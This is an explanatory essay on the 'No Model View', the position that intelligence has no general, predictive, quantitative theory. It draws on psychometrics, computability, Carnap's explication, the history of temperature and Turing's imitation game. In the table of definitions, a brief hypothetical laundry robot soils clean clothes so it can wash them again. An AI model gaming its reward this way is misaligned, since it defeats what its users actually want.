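# The No Model View of intelligence: arguments that no general theory can predict and measure it

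## What the No Model View claims

The No Model View holds that intelligence has no general, predictive, quantitative theory of the kind that physics has for momentum or heat. Someone who holds this view can agree that people, animals and machines solve problems, and that some solve far more of them than others. They deny that any compact set of principles covers all these cases and makes quantitative predictions about new ones. This matters to anyone who forecasts what artificial intelligence will do, since a forecast that intelligence will grow by some amount presupposes that intelligence can be quantified, and usually that it grows according to a law.

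The name "No Model View" is not in common use, and the view does not come from any single author or school. Its arguments come from several fields. Philosophy of mind contributes doubts about judging a mind by its behaviour, and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities by tests, contributes the dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity. Computability theory contributes proofs that no procedure can solve certain problems, and AI forecasting contributes a record of predictions to check. The closest named debate took place among AI safety researchers. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. The page's title includes "something like" because the participants also disagree about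 what the debate is about.

### General, predictive and quantitative

The ideal gas law has all three properties. It relates the pressure p of a sample of gas to its volume V, its amount n (counted in moles) and its absolute temperature T:

pV = nRT

Here R is a constant, about 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. If a vessel of 0.025 cubic metres holds one mole of gas at 300 kelvin (roughly room temperature), the law gives a pressure of 8.314 × 300 / 0.025, or about 99,800 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure.

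The law is general because R does not change from gas to gas, so a chemist who has only ever measured nitrogen can apply it to argon. But it is inaccurate for gases under high pressure or close to condensing, and no single equation gives accurate values for every substance in every condition. It is therefore reasonable to expect a theory of intelligence to have a wide range and known limits, but not to be free of exceptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI systems, should likewise be explicit about where it breaks down, as each branch of physics is. A general theory of intelligence would need a much wider range, since it would also have to cover people and animals, on tasks of every kind.

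A predictive theory can be used to predict cases nobody has yet observed. Many claims about intelligence can't be used this way. The forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* criticizes people who say that an artificial general intelligence would have an advantage because of its "intelligence", as if that explained the advantage. Accepting this claim doesn't allow anyone to make new predictions about what the machine would do.

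A theory that predicts intelligence is different from the theory that intelligence *is* prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the second idea and cites in its favour Gamez's observation that many intelligence tests ask people to continue a sequence of numbers or shapes. It also notes that prediction alone leaves some aspects of intelligence hard to explain, including intelligent behaviour. Even if being intelligent just means predicting well, there might still be no theory for working out how well a given system will predict on a task it has never met.

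Finally, a quantitative theory needs quantities that can be measured without assuming the theory. Thermometers and pressure gauges do this for gases, and doubling the absolute temperature of a gas in a sealed vessel has a definite meaning and result. A ranking is weaker, because judges can rank ten essays without being able to say that the best is twice as good as the fifth.

Plenty of work on intelligence has one or two of these properties. Scores on human intelligence tests are quantitative and weakly predict school grades, but they are not general. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that they have no validity for machines, whose training data contain many similar tests. A scaling law, which is a fitted curve relating an AI system's training resources to its prediction error, is quantitative and can be predictive, but it applies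 only to AI systems trained in a particular way, not to crows or children.

Definitions of intelligence, by contrast, are often very general but predict nothing. Roitblat points out that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had listed 70 of them by 2007, and concludes that there are "many definitions of general intelligence, but no plausible theory of it". One definition he examines equates intelligence with maximising "a certain quantity" in a changing environment. He asks where the choice of quantity comes from, and why maximising it should indicate intelligence. An engineer who knows that pressure is defined as force per unit area knows what to measure, but needs the gas law to predict what the gauge will read, and intelligence has no equivalent law.

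### Four strengths of the claim

"There is no theory of intelligence" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another. Short names help to keep them apart:

- the not-yet claim: no such theory exists today;
- the out-of-reach claim: none is within practical reach;
- the impossibility claim: none is possible, even in principle;
- the no-use claim: a theory exists, or could, but it predicts nothing useful about real systems.

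The not-yet claim is the best supported, and optimists accept much of it. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of deep learning is on its way, write that neural networks reach superhuman performance on many tasks while "we have no unified scientific framework that explains why or how". An earlier essay, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports that AI research had not yet produced a precise theory of how a system acquires cognitive capabilities, and draws on studies of human expertise instead. Roitblat's remark also fits the not-yet claim, because he calls for a theory and does not think one is impossible. He says that it must describe the hidden structures and processes that connect a system's inputs to its behaviour.

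The lack of a general theory so far does not show that one is out of reach. Simon and colleagues answer two arguments that a theory of deep learning is out of reach. The first is that competent people have tried for decades, so a theory would have turned up by now. They reply that the successful systems are recent, that some of the regularities worth explaining appeared only as systems grew in the last few years, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The second is that large language models are too complicated to understand from first principles. They agree that this will be hard, but expect partial theories to be useful long before a complete one arrives, and they point to scaling laws and to rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. They also note that deep learning has an advantage over most sciences because nothing about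 the training process is hidden, and an experimenter can record every weight in the network at every step.

These replies weaken the argument from past failure. They give less support to a general theory of intelligence, because Simon and colleagues expect a narrower theory that would describe the training process and its coarse statistics. They compare this theory to physics. They place an AI system's capabilities, personality and goals at a level they compare to psychology, the level farthest from their own. Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, and answer that breakthroughs will more likely come from human scientists working with AI. If either side is right, the past failures of unaided researchers are weak evidence about what can be found.

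Showing that a general theory of intelligence is impossible requires an argument from principle that rules out every candidate, including those nobody has thought of. Past failures are not enough. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, attempt a similar argument from thermodynamics and mathematics, but their conclusion is about machines, not theories.

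The no-use claim is the odd one out, because it can grant that a theory exists. Taken strictly, it concedes "general", perhaps "quantitative" too, and denies "predictive". *Something like realism about rationality* separates it from the others in a dispute over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that sought mathematical foundations for reliable AI. On the page's reading, Ngo doubted that there was a mathematical theory of rational agents to discover, while another researcher, Rohin Shah, doubted that having one would help. The page reconstructs Shah's case from three premises:

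1. People find it very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it.
2. Real artificial general intelligence would sit at least two levels above a mathematical theory of rational agents.
3. Such theories will always be imprecise.

A level of abstraction lets its user ignore what lies beneath it. A programmer who adds two numbers can ignore the circuits because the layers in between meet their specifications exactly. If each layer were only roughly right, the errors would accumulate. The page also suggests, tentatively, that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it. This seems the harder point for defenders of formal theory to answer, since engineers mostly train AI systems rather than derive them from principles.

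Three of the claims are ordered by strength. If a theory is impossible, it is out of reach, and if it is out of reach, nobody has it yet. The implications don't run the other way. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine as a technology that came before its theory. In 1800, steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for most of a century, but no one could calculate the most work that a given quantity of heat could yield. The not-yet claim was true of heat engines then, but the out-of-reach claim was false, since Sadi Carnot published the core of the answer in 1824. The no-use claim is separate from these three, because showing that one formal theory is useless doesn't rule out a better one, and proving that no perfect theory is possible doesn't rule out a rough one that works.

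### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

The standard example of how to prove an impossibility claim comes from logic, and several arguments about intelligence use the same tools. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann expected logicians to find a systematic method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is provable. Logicians already had such methods for simpler fragments of it. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no method exists for the whole of first-order logic, which required each of them first to define exactly what a method is.

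The informal notion was an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. One example is checking a formula of simple logic by writing out its truth table. The method still counts as effective when the table is too long for anyone to finish by hand, as it is for a formula with 60 variables, which has 2 to the power 60 rows, more than a billion billion.

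Turing replaced the informal notion with an imaginary machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it, which makes it a simple model of the modern computer.

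A number or function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out. The number π is computable because a machine can produce as many of its digits as anyone wants. Most real numbers are not computable, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no numbered list can contain all the real numbers.

The Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Part of the evidence for it is that Church's definitions, which looked nothing like Turing's, turned out to pick out the same functions. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that the thesis matters so much because it turns results about what Turing machines cannot compute into absolute limits on computing agents.

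The original Church-Turing thesis was about a human clerk following rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some claims now made under its name "at best very distant relatives" of it. The original thesis does not state that a brain, or every physical process, does only what a Turing machine could do, so an argument from Turing machines to intelligence needs a further premise to connect them. The 1936 result also left the methods for simpler fragments of logic intact. By the same reasoning, the impossibility of a general theory of intelligence would not rule out good theories of particular kinds of system.

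### Two claims to keep apart from the view

The claim that machines cannot be intelligent is separate from the No Model View, though Landgrebe and Smith combine the two. In a later book, they argue that the brain is a complex system, that mathematics cannot model complex systems predictively, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. They conclude that engineering it is impossible. The premise about mathematics is close to the No Model View, but the conclusion also depends on the premise about emulation, which a supporter of the No Model View need not accept. Engineers can build systems whose behavior they cannot predict. Simon and colleagues observe that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and the networks work.

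*Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some aspect of cognition uncomputable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. It concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI will not eventually match human intelligence. Someone can accept this and still hold that no theory will predict when AI will match humans, or at which tasks first.

The other claim is that intelligence is unreal. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* argues that intelligence is a capacity, a resource for solving problems, and not an entity like a person, so it does not defend this claim despite its title. Capacities are real. A person's health is real, for example, and doctors can often tell that one patient is healthier than another without an equation that gives every organism a health score. Intelligence pluralism, the position that intelligence is many context-bound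 capacities with no common measure, also treats each capacity as real.

### The arguments and their targets

If sound, some arguments for the No Model View would establish more than others. The argument that the concept of intelligence is too vague, for example, often starts from the lack of agreement that *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes across neuroscience, cognitive science and education. That disagreement is evidence that no general theory can predict and measure intelligence yet. Showing that no theory ever could would require a reason why nobody could ever make the concept precise.

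| Argument | Strength it aims at |
|---|---|
| The concept of intelligence is too vague to be the subject of a theory. | Impossibility |
| Observers can judge intelligence only by behaviour, and different inner processes can produce the same behaviour. | Out of reach |
| Intelligence is many capacities, so no single scale fits all systems. | Impossibility, for a theory with one scale |
| Exact measures such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence call for sums that no computer can complete. | No use |
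| No procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program. | Impossibility |
| Physical laws govern every brain and chip, but nobody can calculate intelligent behaviour from them. | No use |
| Intelligence is a pile of special-case solutions, so its "intelligibility" is low. | Impossibility, for a compact theory |
| Present measurements are an unreliable guide to what AI systems will be able to do. | Not yet |

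## Whether the concept is too vague for a theory

The argument from vagueness has three steps:

1. A theory needs a determinate subject. There has to be a fact about which things it covers.
2. "Intelligence" has no agreed definition, and in many cases nobody can say whether the word applies.
3. So there is nothing determinate for a theory of intelligence to be about.

If the argument works, more research won't help, because a theory of intelligence would have no subject to describe. Step 2 is easy to support. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some contradict each other. Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi called it a composite of several functions rather than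 a single ability. The definitions also classify some cases differently. A chess program that never learns is intelligent by Marvin Minsky's definition, the ability to solve hard problems, but not by Roger Schank's, which is getting better over time.

*Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) compares accounts of intelligence from Plato, Kant, Wechsler, Schrödinger and Turing (who proposed a test instead of a definition) and finds that they only partly match. Specialists have not agreed on a definition either. Joseph Chen reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a 2018 survey offered them nine, and 56 per cent agreed with the most popular one.

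Legg and Hutter drew a more hopeful conclusion from their collection of definitions. They point out that many of the definitions share three features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it concerns success at goals, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They summarize these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express this as a formula called universal intelligence. The definitions do overlap, but the summary leaves out the points in dispute. It does not resolve the disagreement between Jensen and Anastasi, and nobody knows how wide a "wide range" has to be. Legg and Hutter also grant that no definition is objectively the correct one. Step 2 therefore holds, and the argument depends on step 1.

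### Borderline cases and double meanings

People who call intelligence "vague" may mean that the word has borderline cases, that it has several meanings, or that it explains nothing. These faults have different remedies.

The concept of intelligence is vague in the strict sense, because it has borderline cases. Slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, and jumping spiders change their hunting movements to suit their prey, yet most people would hesitate to call either intelligent. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, proposes treating intelligence as a matter of degree instead of looking for a threshold, so that even a single cell has a little. One reason is that people draw the line around feats that impress them, such as proving theorems, and leave out abilities such as recognising a friend's face, which engineers found very hard to reproduce. Such borderline cases don't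 rule out a theory, since there is a theory of temperature even though no sharp line separates hot from cold. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree helps less with pairs that nobody can rank, such as a great physicist and a great composer, because they lack a common scale.

Vastola also relates an argument from a talk by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flying some hundreds of feet to flying tens of miles without needing to define flying. In the same way, people can see that AI systems are improving without defining intelligence. That seems right, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a theory. Aeronautical engineers did develop a theory of flight, but its equations use lift, drag and thrust and have no term for flight itself.

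Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness, since each meaning of an ambiguous word may be clear. Writers on AI use "intelligence" to mean an individual's cognitive abilities, the kind that IQ tests sample, and also the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving goals takes more than cognitive ability. For example, sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes fuel, machine tools and thousands of people working together, as well as clever engineers. Human brains do not seem to have improved much in the past 20,000 years, but the range of things people can do has grown enormously.

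Arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning of intelligence to the other. Suppose an AI system beats every person on every cognitive test. It is then more intelligent than people in the sense of individual ability. Intelligence in the sense of achieving goals includes the power to create technology, but the test results alone are not enough to conclude that the system will transform technology within months. That conclusion also requires individual cognitive ability to be the main bottleneck to technological progress, rather than energy, factories or slow experiments. Forecasters can disagree about this even if they agree on every test score.

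The remedy for an ambiguous word is to split it into separate concepts. Around 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found two concepts behind the disputes over "probability": how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often an event occurs in the long run. Chen explains that Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. Researchers still use both concepts. If intelligence splits in the same way, there could be a theory of each part, but it would be a mistake to look for a single general theory of intelligence.

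### The substitution test

Alexander Kruel's forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* offers two exercises for detecting empty explanations. The first is to delete "intelligence" from a sentence and check whether it still makes the same claim. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology". The second is to replace the word with "magic", so that a machine uses superhuman magic to gain physical manipulators through the internet. If the original and altered sentences fit exactly the same outcomes, the word added nothing. Kruel does not object to saying that a machine sorts a list by quicksort, because quicksort is a specific sorting procedure and anyone can work out what it will do.

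A commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" to "fast". Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or lazy competitors. Likewise, saying that General Lee won battles through intelligence rules out more troops, better weapons and luck.

The comparison shows a weakness in the deletion exercise, because "fast" would fail it too. "The cheetah will win" predicts the same result with or without "because it is fast". But the explanation affects what to expect in other races, since a fast cheetah should win again from a level start and one that relied on a head start should not. An explanation can help predict other cases even when it adds nothing to the prediction for this one, and Kruel's exercises examine only one case at a time.

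Testing those further implications is harder for generals than for cheetahs, because tactical ability can't be measured directly, as speed can with a stopwatch. Another commenter pointed out that one in sixteen evenly matched generals will win four battles in a row by chance. If half of all generals had the skill to win every battle and the rest won half their battles by chance, a general with four straight wins would have a 16/17, or about 94 per cent, probability of having the skill. If only one general in a hundred had it, the probability would be about 14 per cent. Evidence from outside the battlefield would help, such as the general's results at chess or in wargames. Used this way, the concept of intelligence yields predictions, because it links success at one task to success at another. The first commenter gave the example of a dog, which would be very bad at generalship, chess and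 mathematics, whatever training it got.

Kruel's follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, concedes that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but argues that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how probable or how large an AI's advantage is. The post compares the word to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which writers typed wherever they needed to solve a plot problem, leaving consultants to fill in the jargon. The comparison is unfair, because "tech" in those scripts ruled nothing out. The narrower complaint about estimates is much harder to answer. We can infer very little about how far some future machine will outperform people from the fact that people outperform dogs at almost every intellectual task. But the lack of a measure supports only the claim that no general theory can predict and measure intelligence yet.

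### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. Aaronson published both sides in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*.

Pinker defends IQ as a way of comparing people, but considers it irrelevant to AI. He says it summarises differences within the narrow range that people occupy, much as a pentathlon score does for athletes. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but the combined score does not explain how bodies work, and nobody could design a superathlete by extrapolating it. Pinker adds that if superintelligence just meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. He compares the word "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone could recognise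 Superman, but no single advanced physiology underlies flight, great strength and X-ray vision. Engineers built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays by quite different means.

Aaronson replies that a concept is coherent if people could recognise an instance of it. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible but coherent, while a square circle is incoherent. Since Pinker had granted that people could recognise a superintelligence, the only question left was whether one could exist. Aaronson imagines something that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as far as von Neumann surpassed an average person, and sees no physical obstacle to it. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, and evolution did not shape it for number theory. Aaronson also answers the charge that the concept lumps unlike abilities together.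 He argues that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same of the computer, then an imaginary device that would do sums, play music and carry messages.

Pinker answered that what people would recognize in a hypothetical case is too subjective a standard for science. He added that imagination is a poor guide to technology, as when people in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners.

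Aaronson has the stronger argument on coherence. The computer shows that a single mechanism can support abilities that look unrelated, so a list of such abilities is not evidence that they have no common mechanism. But being able to recognise intelligence does not mean we can measure it. People could recognise a hot day long before they could say how much hotter it was than the day before. Pinker's strongest point is that a score built from differences between people may mean nothing for machines, and that would apply even if intelligence had an exact definition.

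### How temperature became a number

The history of temperature, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature*, is the best-known counterexample to step 1. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint of 1693 that thermometer makers worked by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* lists some of what scientists had to settle before they could put a number on "how hot", including what could count as a fixed point and how to compare different instruments.

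People first judged temperature by sensation. They trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly matched what they felt, and then used the thermometers to correct what they felt. For example, if someone takes one hand out of cold water and the other out of hot water and puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermometer gives one reading.

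To put numbers on the scale, thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but water can rise above its usual boiling point without boiling. Even with fixed points, thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees disagreed in between. NYU's lecture notes give figures from Chang: when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter would already need to know the true temperatures. The conference abstract *measurement hermeneutics and standardization* describes the same circular problem for humidity and quality of life.

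Physicists got out of the circle gradually. In the 1840s Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which required no theory of heat, and found that air thermometers agreed best. In 1848 William Thomson used Carnot's theory of heat engines to define a temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Physicists still disagreed about what temperature was. Rumford had identified it with the frequency of molecular vibrations, John Herapath with the speed of molecules, and John Waterston with their mass times the square of their speed. Chang calls this gradual process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as inquiry that begins from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that position.

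If step 1 means that a subject must be determinate before anyone starts on a theory of it, step 1 is false, because temperature became determinate while scientists were developing a theory of it. This does not mean that intelligence will do the same. Phlogiston and vital force were also vague at first, and chemists gave up the one and biologists the other.

The two cases also differ in a way that favours the sceptic. The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave different numbers, but in Chang's figures all three readings rise together, so they rank baths in the same order from cooler to hotter. Intelligence tests do not even produce the same ranking once machines take them. Pinker's digit-recalling program scores higher than every human on one test and cannot attempt most of the others.

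Intelligence also lacks fixed reference points for a scale. Test makers score IQ relative to other people, and they have to keep resetting the scale because average scores have risen by something like 5 to 25 points per generation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts this with the metre, which began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. It also warns that even large international school surveys underrepresent the variety of the world's population, which can distort claims that an AI system has reached "human level". *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI measurement "nascent" and says it lacks the formal foundations of physical and psychological measurement.

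Philosophers also disagree about what this kind of refinement achieves. Some conclude that measurements developed this way cannot convey facts independent of human interests. Isaac argues that successful measurement does reveal a limited set of stable features of the world. That argument would support a measure of intelligence that already succeeded, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one.

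### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept by an exact one "explication". It makes little sense, Carnap thought, to ask whether an explication is correct. The useful question is how satisfactory it is, by four criteria:

- similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one;
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use and tie it to other scientific concepts;
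- fruitfulness: it figures in many general statements, such as empirical laws;
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Zoologists gave up some similarity to the everyday concept of fish when they stopped counting whales as fish, but they gained a more useful category. Carnap gives temperature as an example of a fruitful quantity because it occurs in many laws. But numbers alone do not make a concept fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity exactly, by describing a test for it, then dropped it after finding no laws that connected it with anything else.

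Chen uses the criteria to judge six definitions of intelligence that might cover both people and machines, and gives the verdicts in words, without numerical scores.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Too narrow: leaves out infants and animals | Good, unless AI gets its own tests | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
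| Solving complex problems | Flawed: a person gains intelligence by climbing into a powerful robot | Poor: what counts as "complex" varies | Useful in education and AI, but hard to test at high levels | Excellent |
| Maximising reward | Poor: a laundry robot could soil clean clothes to wash them again | Weak: "reward" differs between people and machines | Good for comparing AI systems, poor for comparing them with people | Excellent |
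| Adapting to environments | Too broad: lets in viruses | Can be high | Limited: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor: children would outrank adults | Weak: "learning" differs between people and machines | Satisfactory | Weaker: assumes unlimited data |
| Predicting accurately | Incomplete: lets in weather-forecasting systems | Some problems | High | Excellent |

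Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction. If two people both foresee a good olive harvest, the one who reserves the olive presses in advance and rents them out at the peak is more intelligent. Chen considers this definition the most satisfactory, though slightly less simple.

Someone else could apply the same criteria and choose differently, because there is no rule for how much similarity to give up for a gain in fruitfulness. Some of the verdicts also rely on current opinion. One of Chen's objections to learning efficiency is that it would rank AI systems far above people, contrary to the prevailing view. But zoologists rejected the prevailing view that whales are fish, and a good explication of intelligence might have to contradict some opinions about machines.

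It is easy to define intelligence exactly. Chen gives the example of defining it as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, a measurable definition that nobody would accept. Making the concept fruitful is much harder, and Chen concedes that only later science can show whether it is. Critics therefore cannot reasonably demand a proven definition before the research begins.

### Intelligence without an essence

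Scott Alexander responds to the argument from vagueness in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that people can expect AI to become much more intelligent without believing in any essence of intelligence, because ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for a long list of claims about lifting, boxing and grip. The shorthand works because the claims are nearly always true or false together. It fails for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might each win at different things, but nobody concludes that strength is a useless idea. Einstein is likewise more intelligent than a toddler, even though the question "Einstein or Beethoven?" may have no answer.

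Alexander also says that people would do well to stop talking about strength if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength or with winning fights. For intelligence, Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. This is close to the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so either SAT score accounts for roughly half the variation in the other.

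Those figures describe people, and abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines. As evidence about machines, Alexander notes that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the test, and that developers who added computing power and training data outdid those who tried to program in an understanding of language. This is some evidence that these abilities also go together within one family of AI systems. It is enough for Alexander's purpose, which is to show that the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, is coherent. Alexander says that whether one will happen is a separate question.

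Someone could accept all of this and still hold the No Model View. A set of correlations supports the claim that GPT-4 is more intelligent than GPT-2, but it does not measure the difference or predict how the next system will do on a task nobody has tried.

The argument from vagueness could still reach its conclusion if it required a theory to have a determinate subject only by the time it is finished. It would then also have to claim that no sharpened concept of intelligence will ever be both close to the ordinary one and fruitful. That claim is a prediction about research, and the concept's present vagueness is weak evidence for it. Temperature and vital force were both once vague, but scientists found laws only for temperature. Better evidence would be a reason to think that human and machine abilities have no common order, or that observers cannot learn enough about a mind from the outside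 to discover that order.

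## Whether intelligence can be judged only by behaviour

Nobody observes intelligence directly. A teacher infers it from a pupil's answers, and a biologist infers it from what a crow does with a piece of wire. One argument for the No Model View starts from this fact. Any finite record of behaviour fits many inner mechanisms, which may behave differently in situations outside the record. Calling a system intelligent therefore summarises what it has done so far but gives no grounds for predicting what it will do next. If that is right, no amount of recorded behaviour would make a predictive theory of intelligence possible.

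Two machines that look alike from the outside can illustrate the premise about mechanisms. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) points out that an observer can't normally tell whether a computer contains a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π looks much the same. For example, one machine might turn left or right by an electronic coin toss, while another turns left when the next digit of π is even and right when it is odd. After a thousand turns both look random, but anyone who knows the π machine's rule can predict all its turns, while nobody can predict the coin machine's. Later in the paper, Turing defied anyone to predict a short program's new replies from its old ones, a challenge now known as Turing's Wager.

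### Turing's imitation game

Turing wanted to discuss whether machines can think without first defining "think". He proposed a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as when the man played. Most later versions of this "Turing test" ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person.

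Turing treated passing his test as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail. The computer scientist Shieber (2004) compares the test to checking that something is a metre long by holding it against an object of that length. People can also measure other lengths by marking a metre rule in centimetres or laying it end to end, but comparing a machine with a human contestant shows only whether the two match, so passing the test doesn't give a numerical measure of intelligence.

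AI systems have now passed some versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which each judge talked to a person and an AI system at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and in 36 per cent without those instructions. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) offers a reason why acting a part might matter so much. On Kabbach's reading, the test is meant to detect average human intelligence, including average mistakes, but developers train AI systems to give better answers than an average person would. Kabbach therefore thought such systems unlikely to pass, but allowed that developers could train them to make ordinary mistakes.

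Philosophers usually read Turing's test in one of two ways. On the behaviourist reading, a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent. On the inductive reading, its behaviour is evidence of the right kind of processing inside. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, rejects both. A behaviourist could more simply set the machine some tasks, and would have no reason to build the test on deception or include a human rival. And in a 1952 radio discussion Turing agreed that the judges may not examine the machine's method, which fits poorly with the idea that the test is meant to find out about its internal processing.

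Proudfoot relies on a 1948 paper in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept. The paper describes an earlier form of the imitation game, in which a weak chess player faces either another weak player or someone following a chess program with pencil and paper, and tries to tell which. Turing had tried something like this. He wrote that one person might consider a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

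This makes intelligence resemble colour. On one account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Proudfoot reads Turing as holding, similarly, that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent.

A supporter of the No Model View might argue that if people stop seeing intelligence once they can predict a machine, nobody will ever have a predictive theory of something they regard as intelligent. Turing said in 1952 that seeing cause and effect at work in a brain makes its activity look like "unimaginative donkey-work". But the observer's reaction has changed, not the machine, and the observer can now predict the machine better than before. Turing's interrogator is also an average person, not an AI expert, so an expert could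 know all the machine's rules without affecting the verdict.

Colour also shows that a property can depend on observers and still have a quantitative theory. In 1931 an international commission averaged the results of experiments on 17 people into a "standard observer". Colour scientists can use it to calculate from the spectra of two lights whether a typical person will see them as the same colour, even when the spectra are quite different. Someone might build a similar standard to predict which machines people will judge to be intelligent, but it would not help predict whether a machine can prove a theorem.

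### Ryle and Dennett on what the word predicts

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that words like "intelligent" describe dispositions. Calling a glass brittle means that it would break easily if struck, not that a hidden event is happening inside it. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself only in breaking, intelligence shows itself in indefinitely many ways. A good chess player, for example, makes strong moves, spots other people's blunders, explains why a plan fails and adapts when an opponent does something strange. For the same reason, a single bull's-eye doesn't prove that someone is a good shot. Ryle advised looking at the next few shots, whether the shooter allows for the wind, and what they tell the person beside them.

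Ryle's account undermines the claim that "intelligent" only sums up past performance. Calling someone a good shot, like calling a cheetah fast, is also a claim about future attempts. Ryle compared such statements to a ticket that allows its holder to infer one fact from another, but he did not provide a way to calculate how far those inferences hold.

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does, and that there is no deeper fact to find. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from the currents in its circuits, and usually doesn't know its program. But they can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. If the computer has only one legal move out of check, the player can predict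 that move with near certainty.

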